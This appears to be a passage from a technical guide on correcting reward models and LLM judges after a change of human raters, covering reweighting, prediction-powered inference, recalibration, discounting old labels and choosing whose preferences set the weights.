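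Li and colleagues see more of the disagreement as meaningful. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. But these models included a separate baseline for each prompt and none for each rater. The same omission invalidated POPQUORN's demographic findings, so the significance of particular traits is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the differences are real, because adapting safety models to individual raters' judgments improved predictions of those judgments.

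Filtering on true repeats would be better, but it would introduce a different bias, because it may remove people who read both responses carefully and had no strong preference. Someone who picks A 90% of the time gives the same answer twice in 82% of cases, while someone who picks A 55% of the time does so in only 50.5%. If each type makes up half of the pool, the pool picks A 72.5% of the time. Dropping the less consistent half raises this to 90% and raises the reward model's margin from 0.97 to 2.20.

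Before filtering, a team can check whether the raters it plans to drop are inconsistent everywhere or only on close calls. Raters who contradict themselves on obvious choices, such as a correct answer against gibberish, are probably not reading. If raters are inconsistent only when the responses are similar, dropping them removes real indifference between those responses. The team should also look at the choices these raters did repeat. If those choices differ from everyone else's in one direction, the filter would remove a point of view along with the noise.

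## Correcting the proxy or its scores

Once a team knows why its proxy and its raters disagree, it can choose a correction that suits the cause. Each correction depends on an assumption that the team should check first.

| Diagnosed cause | Correction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A changed prompt, interface or set of instructions | Restore the old version, or collect new labels under the new one | Nothing else changed at the same time |
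| A different mix of rater groups | Reweight the ratings | The raters in each group resemble the rest of that group |
| A judge that is too lenient or too strict on average | Prediction-powered inference | The human-labelled items are a random sample |
| Noisier raters | Replace careless raters or collect more ratings | The errors favour neither response |
| New kinds of content | Label some of it and retrain | The people labelling it represent the target |
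| Changed preferences | Recalibrate or retrain | The new raters represent the target |

No published study has tested any of these corrections on a real change of annotation vendor. The evidence for them comes from statistical theory, simulations and related rating tasks.

### Reweighting the raters

Post-stratification gives each rater a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the raters

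Suppose a new vendor supplies 300 younger and 700 older raters, but half of the target population is younger. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, and each older rater gets 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If 60% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones prefer response A, the raw share for A is 46% and the weighted share is 50%. To train a reward model on these ratings, the team multiplies the log loss of each comparison by the rater's weight.

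Unequal weights make the result less precise. The usual measure is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which here is 1,000² / 1,190, or about 840. That is a modest loss. But if the vendor had supplied only 20 younger raters and 980 older ones, each younger rater would count 25 times, and the effective sample size would be 78.

Small groups become common when a team weights by several characteristics at once. Two genders, six age bands, four levels of education and ten countries make 480 combinations, and many will contain one or two raters or none. Multilevel regression deals with this by pulling the estimate for each small group towards what the rest of the data predict for it. In a simple version, the weight on a group's own average is

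n / (n + variance within groups / variance between groups)

where n is the number of raters in the group. Suppose groups typically differ by 10 percentage points and each rater casts one vote, so that the ratio of variances is 0.25/0.01 = 25. If four out of five raters in a group prefer A and the model predicts 50% for that group, the estimate is 55%, because five raters get a weight of only 17%. If 80 out of 100 prefer A, the estimate is 74%. The team then averages the group estimates using population shares, as HUMAINE does with census figures.

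A model that only adds up the separate effects of each trait, as HUMAINE's does, can make wrong predictions for a small group. Petrova and colleagues checked for preferences specific to a combination of traits by comparing how often people with each combination called a tie. Other teams could run the same check.

Weights can't supply the opinions of people who aren't in the pool. If a vendor has no raters over 65, multilevel regression will still produce a figure for that group, but it is an extrapolation from younger people. Weights also can't undo a change within a group, as the earlier example of younger and older raters showed. And weighting by age doesn't correct for the difference between young people who rate chatbots for a living and young people who use one.

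### Correcting a judge's average

A team often wants to know how good a product is on average, and has far more judge scores than human ones. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's average error, then removes that error from the large set:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + (human average − judge's average on the labelled items)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 responses, for an average score of 0.70. New raters label 400 of the same responses. On those 400, the judge averages 0.71 and the raters average 0.62, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.71) = 0.61.

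*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The proof assumes that the team chose the labelled items at random. If raters labelled only responses that users had complained about, the judge would probably look too lenient, and the correction would be too large.

A poor judge still costs precision. If it disagrees with the raters on many individual items, the average error is itself uncertain. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore starts from the human average and adds only a fraction λ of the information from the judge:

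tuned average = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

For the example above, the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge, using the best λ for each case:

| Judge disagrees with raters on | Human labels only | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of items | 400 | 570 | 650 |
| 25% of items | 400 | 390 | 500 |

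At 25% disagreement, the plain correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned correction still helps, but it has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only in large samples, and cites evidence that it can do worse with very few labels. Its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. That is only the minimum for running the calculation, and in this example 15 labels would leave a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more.

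Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves the ranking of individual responses unchanged. A judge that scores a flattering answer above a candid one will still do so after the correction. A team that trains a model against the judge, or uses the judge to pick the best of several drafts, needs a different remedy.

### Why a correction doesn't transfer

It is tempting to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result. An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, makes this easy. It uses the share of good responses the judge passes (sensitivity) and the share of bad ones it fails (specificity):

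corrected average = (judge's average + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, called J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. If J is 0.2, a 1-point error becomes a 5-point error in the result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which reusing one correction for two models reversed their ranking. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model ranked them correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points, and its interval also excluded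 the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. Even good values didn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the differences in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

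The study kept the answer key fixed and varied the models, but the same reasoning applies when the raters change, because sensitivity and specificity depend on whose labels count as correct. A correction based on the old vendor's labels therefore estimates the labels the old vendor would have given.

### Sending human labels where the judge is worst

If a judge represents some groups worse than others, a team can spend more of its labelling budget on those groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tests an automatic way to do this. The method first collects some human ratings at random. It trains a small model to predict the language model's error from a rater's demographics, then requests more ratings from the groups with the largest predicted errors, updating the predictions after each batch. Finally, it gives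 less weight to ratings from groups it sampled heavily and uses prediction-powered inference to estimate each group's average.

The experiments tested the method on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings, with GPT-5.2 as the main language model and a budget of 200 human ratings. People aged 50 and over were the hardest group to represent.

| Typical error, in percentage points | Random sampling | Targeted sampling |
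|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of three age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The older group gained a little, but the other groups lost more. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they designed the method for the hardest groups, not the average. In simulations, targeting was most useful when a group made up less than 10% of the data and the language model's error rates differed between groups by more than 20 points.

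The politeness result is fragile. Random sampling picked about nine ratings out of 200 from people aged 50 and over, which implies that only about 46 of the 1,000 ratings in the test came from them. The "true" average for this group therefore depends on the rating habits of very few people, the same weakness that undid POPQUORN's original findings. Mehrotra and colleagues also compared their method only with random sampling, and not with setting a quota, which a team could do if it already knew which group it was concerned about. Nobody has tested targeted labelling on reward models or on judges of chatbot responses, though the paper suggests both.

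### Asking the judge to play a missing group

An easier approach is to tell the judge to answer as a member of the group missing from the rater pool. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models that rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts on a five-point scale. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from real members of the group, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt.

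Demographic profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which teams normally use as judges, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect was close to zero, but profiles moved these judges closer to White raters, men and people with a college degree, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Most of the harm was in ratings of offensiveness, where telling a judge to answer as a Black person moved its ratings about 0.3 points further from those of Black raters on the five-point scale. The profile of a Black woman caused the largest harm.

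The profiles tended to raise the judges' offensiveness ratings whoever they described. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's ratings were 0.003 above the overall average, but the profile of a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Black raters' ratings were 0.052 above the average, and the profile of a Black person raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. The result for women is more convincing because the human ratings come from POPQUORN, which has too few raters to establish a gap as small as 0.052.

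Occhipinti and colleagues also found that judges without a profile matched White and college-educated raters best. But an earlier study, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), compared three language models on four tasks and found no consistent lean towards any gender, race or level of education. The probability of a model agreeing with a rater stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group, and the choice of model and prompt mattered more. That study measured agreement with raters' labels, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, so both could be right. Either way, a team can't assume that a profile will make up for a group missing from its rater pool. It needs at least some real raters from that group, and can then use their ratings directly.

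### Recalibrating without retraining

When preferences have changed, the smallest correction is to rescale the reward model's margins. In the earlier Chow test example, the new raters' choices implied a slope of 0.7, so the team would multiply every margin by 0.7. Rescaling needs only a few hundred comparisons and makes the predicted probabilities more accurate. It never changes which response scores higher, so it can't help if the new raters prefer different responses. But in training, shrinking every margin to 70% has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from the starting model about 43% stronger.

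Rescaling is a mistake if the slope fell because raters were clicking at random, since the team would be copying their errors.

A correction can change which response wins only if it includes the feature that the new raters value differently. If they dislike length with a coefficient of −0.8 per 100 words, the team can subtract 0.8 from a response's score for every 100 words. A response that led by 0.5 but is 100 words longer than its rival then trails by 0.3. This works well if only the preference about length changed, and the team should test it on comparisons it didn't use to estimate the coefficient.

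*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many features at once. Suppose that, among pairs where the first answer is much longer, a judge is often about 60% confident in that answer, but people choose it only 45% of the time. The method lowers the judge's confidence there to about 45%, so the judge now prefers the shorter answer. It makes similar corrections for the order of the answers and for answers from the judge's own model family. It can also find errors that nobody has named, if they show up in a numerical summary of the text. The paper reports smaller biases and better predictions on five benchmarks, and proves that naming a suspected bias gives a stronger guarantee than leaving the method to find it. The method groups items, not raters, and would fit whichever raters supplied the labels.

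Teams can also adjust an LLM judge by putting the new raters' decisions in its prompt as examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how the mix of "yes" and "no" examples affects a judge by changing only the mix and keeping the answers fixed. Too many "yes" examples inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving the judge's agreement with people. An equal skew towards "no" did little harm. If a new vendor's raters approve most responses, a random handful of their decisions could make the judge much too lenient. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different sets.

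### How much old data to keep

Retraining gives the proxy the most freedom to change, but the team has to decide how many of the old ratings to keep. Using only new ones avoids copying outdated preferences but may leave too little data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same choice for economic forecasts. They proved that, in a linear regression, keeping some data from before a break is often best. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when the new data are noisier than the old, and when there are few new data.

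Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights. For a simple average with one break at a known date,

weight of a new observation / weight of an old one = 1 + number of old observations × (change in the average / standard deviation)²

Suppose a team has 1,000 old votes and 100 new ones on the same question, and wants to estimate the share of new raters who prefer A. A single vote has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points.

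| True change in the share | Best weight of a new vote | Typical error, new votes only | Typical error, all votes equal | Typical error, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.6 old votes | 5.0 points | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 points | 41 old votes | 5.0 points | 9.2 points | 4.5 points |

After a small change, discarding the old votes doubles the error. After a large one, weighting old and new votes equally nearly doubles it, and even the best weighting is only slightly more accurate than using the new votes alone. With 1,000 new votes instead of 100, the old votes would barely reduce the error after a 10-point change.

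But the team doesn't know the size of the change. An estimate from 100 new votes has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't reliably distinguish a 2-point change from a 10-point one. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that estimated the best trade-off generally did slightly worse than discarding the data from before the estimated break. When the break was small, they got better results by averaging forecasts from models trained on periods of different lengths. They also tried holding back the most recent quarter of the data and choosing the training period that predicted it best. A lab could adapt this by training several reward models with different weights on the old ratings and keeping the one that best predicts the choices of new raters left out of training.

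A team can also test whether the change is large enough to justify discarding the old ratings. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) provides a test of whether a forecast based only on the later data would be more accurate, whereas the usual test checks only whether the relation changed at all. For a break at a known date, this raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 7.00. In a large collection of US economic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times less common than a standard test suggested. The Chow statistic of 5.0 in the earlier example falls between the two thresholds, so the raters have probably changed, but there isn't yet good evidence that the team would predict their choices better by dropping the old ratings.

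These results are for squared error in fairly simple models. A reward model has billions of parameters, which makes old data more valuable, but it also starts from a pretrained language model, which makes old data less valuable. Only an experiment with held-out raters can show which effect is larger.

### Discounting old labels gradually

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies the loss for each comparison by a discount factor once for every step of its age. With a factor of 0.95, a comparison counts half as much after about 14 steps and 8% as much after 50.

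The researchers simulated a change of raters by using one reward model to label comparisons before a certain date and another to label those after it, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. Discounting older comparisons improved accuracy on current preferences by as much as 20% over ordinary DPO when the change was recent and reversed most of the preferences. The two methods were about equally accurate when the change affected 70% of the comparisons or fewer, and discounting did not reduce accuracy when there was no change. In a separate test, preferences moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Putting the date in the prompt made little difference.

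All of these changes were artificial, and discounting helped most when they were extreme. OpenAI's early reward models lost only 2 to 3 points on labellers they hadn't trained on, so a change of vendor is unlikely to reverse 90% of preferences. The experiments are better evidence that discounting is a low-risk precaution than that it would help after an ordinary change of raters.

A smooth discount also suits slow drift better than a sudden change. Pesaran and colleagues show that after a single break, the best weights are constant within each period and jump at the break. If a vendor took over on 1 June, a rating from 30 May is no more relevant than one from the previous January. They also find that uncertainty about the date of a break generally harms the weights more than uncertainty about its size, which is another reason to keep a dated log of vendors.

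### Keeping groups or individuals separate

A team that expects its raters or users to keep changing can train a separate reward model for each group and combine the predictions:

overall preference for A = sum over groups of (group's share × group's predicted preference for A)

With a separate model for each group, the team can adjust to an older user base by changing the groups' shares, without retraining. It can also see where the groups disagree, which a single model hides. But each model has less data. Demographics predict individual choices poorly, so separate models are worthwhile only where a bridging sample has shown a clear gap between groups, as it might between pharmacists and generalists on drug questions.

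Some methods adapt to each person rather than to groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons, without retraining. After a change of vendor, such a model could in principle adjust to each new rater, but the owner would still have to decide how to combine the raters' preferences into one default answer. If the new labels come from users, the model may also adapt to careless clicks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tracks each user's choices over time, estimates how attentive the user is, and trains only on labels from attentive users. This is reasonable if the others are inattentive, but as with paid raters, the filter could also remove people with no strong preference.

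### Splicing old and new scores

Correcting a proxy interrupts its history. If a retrained judge gives lower marks, a chart of product quality will fall on the day of the switch even though the product is the same. To join the two series, the team runs both judges on the same responses and converts one scale to the other:

converted score = new mean + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (old score − old mean)

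Suppose that on 500 shared responses, the old judge's scores average 7.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the new judge's average 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Matching the means and standard deviations converts an old score of 8 to 7.5 and an old score of 6 to 4.5. Subtracting a constant 0.6 would give 7.4 and 5.4, which is only 0.1 too low for the better response but 0.9 too high for the worse one.

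The conversion assumes that both judges measure the same thing on different scales. If the old judge rewarded thoroughness and the new one rewards brevity, no formula can convert one judge's scores into the other's. A low correlation between their scores on the shared responses can be a sign of this problem. So can large differences between conversions fitted separately for each topic, which mean that a single formula won't work. For reward models, splicing win rates is better than splicing raw scores, because raw scores have no fixed zero.

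Every splice also adds error that later data can't remove. If each splice is uncertain by 1 point, a comparison across four changes of raters is uncertain by 2 points before counting any other noise. The team should keep the original figures and mark the date of each splice, so anyone who doubts a conversion can redo it.

### Checks before release

A corrected proxy will usually predict the ratings used to correct it, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that the correction worked. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that a reward model can be very accurate on familiar data without producing a well-behaved language model. The first useful check is to compare the proxy's scores with ratings from people who supplied none of the labels, and to report the results for each topic and group. A correction that improves the average by 2 points but worsens results on medical questions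 by 10 points is probably not worth releasing.

If the proxy will be used for training, the team also has to test the models that training produces. It can train one small model against the old proxy and another against the corrected one, then ask raters which responses they prefer without telling them which model wrote each one. Detecting a 54% win rate for the model trained against the corrected proxy with 80% power takes about 1,200 independent comparisons. People with a different role, such as those who wrote the standard, should also review some of the responses, because they may notice problems that users don't, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The team should keep the old proxy and the last language model from before the change in case it has to revert to them.

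### When to leave the proxy alone

If the target is a fixed written standard, the new raters may have misread it, and retraining on their labels would teach the proxy the same misreading. A team can check for this by asking people who know the standard well to judge a sample of disputed items without seeing the proxy's or the raters' judgments. If they agree with the proxy on, for example, 150 out of 200 items, the raters need better instructions and the proxy should mostly stay as it is. These experts should also judge some undisputed items, since the proxy and the raters may make the same mistake.

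Many proxies combine qualities that should follow users' preferences with qualities that should not. A company may want the tone of its medical answers to suit its users, but want the content to follow clinical guidance whatever users think. If a single score covers both, retraining it after users' tastes change would let that change affect accuracy as well as tone. With separate scores, the team can update the tone score and leave the accuracy score unchanged.

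### Whose preferences should set the weights

When the target is a population's preferences, every correction in this section needs someone to choose the population. In the running example, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer response A, and the choice decides which response wins:

| Basis for the weights | Younger people's share | Overall preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| The product's users | 80% | 56% |
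| The general population | 30% | 46% |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 50% |

The argument for weighting by users is that they are the people who read the answers. But this leaves out people the product has already driven away. Weighting by time spent or messages sent favors the people who stayed even more, because it gives the heaviest users the most influence.

The argument for targeting the general population's preferences is that a widely used model also affects people who never open it, such as patients whose doctors consult it. *Users as Annotators* goes further and defines its target as the share of the whole human population that prefers a response. But people who never use a product may have no considered view of its answers, and the public's opinion is irrelevant for a specialist tool.

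Equal weights keep a small group from being outvoted every time, but the result depends on how the team draws the groups. If the team splits older people into two groups and gives all three groups equal weight, support for A falls from 50% to 47% and B wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Mehrotra and colleagues object to averaging when reasonable people disagree, and instead report a separate figure for each group. This is a good way to present an evaluation, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should say by default unless the product adapts to each user. Vote shares also don't measure how much people care. If 90% of raters find a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and 10% find it degrading, the joke will win under any weights that roughly follow population shares. A company that thinks this is wrong needs a rule that protects the minority, such as a written standard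 on demeaning content, because changing the weights a little won't change the result.

A similar disagreement is over whether past or present preferences should count. Son and colleagues discount old labels because they treat present preferences as the ones that matter. That makes sense if people have learned something since they gave those labels, but less sense if the product itself has changed what they like, for example by getting them used to flattery.

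A team can't use statistics to choose between these views, but it can find where the choice matters by calculating each pair's winner under each set of weights. The winner will probably be the same for most pairs. For the rest, someone has to choose the population, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise the team could pick whichever weights make its existing proxy look accurate.
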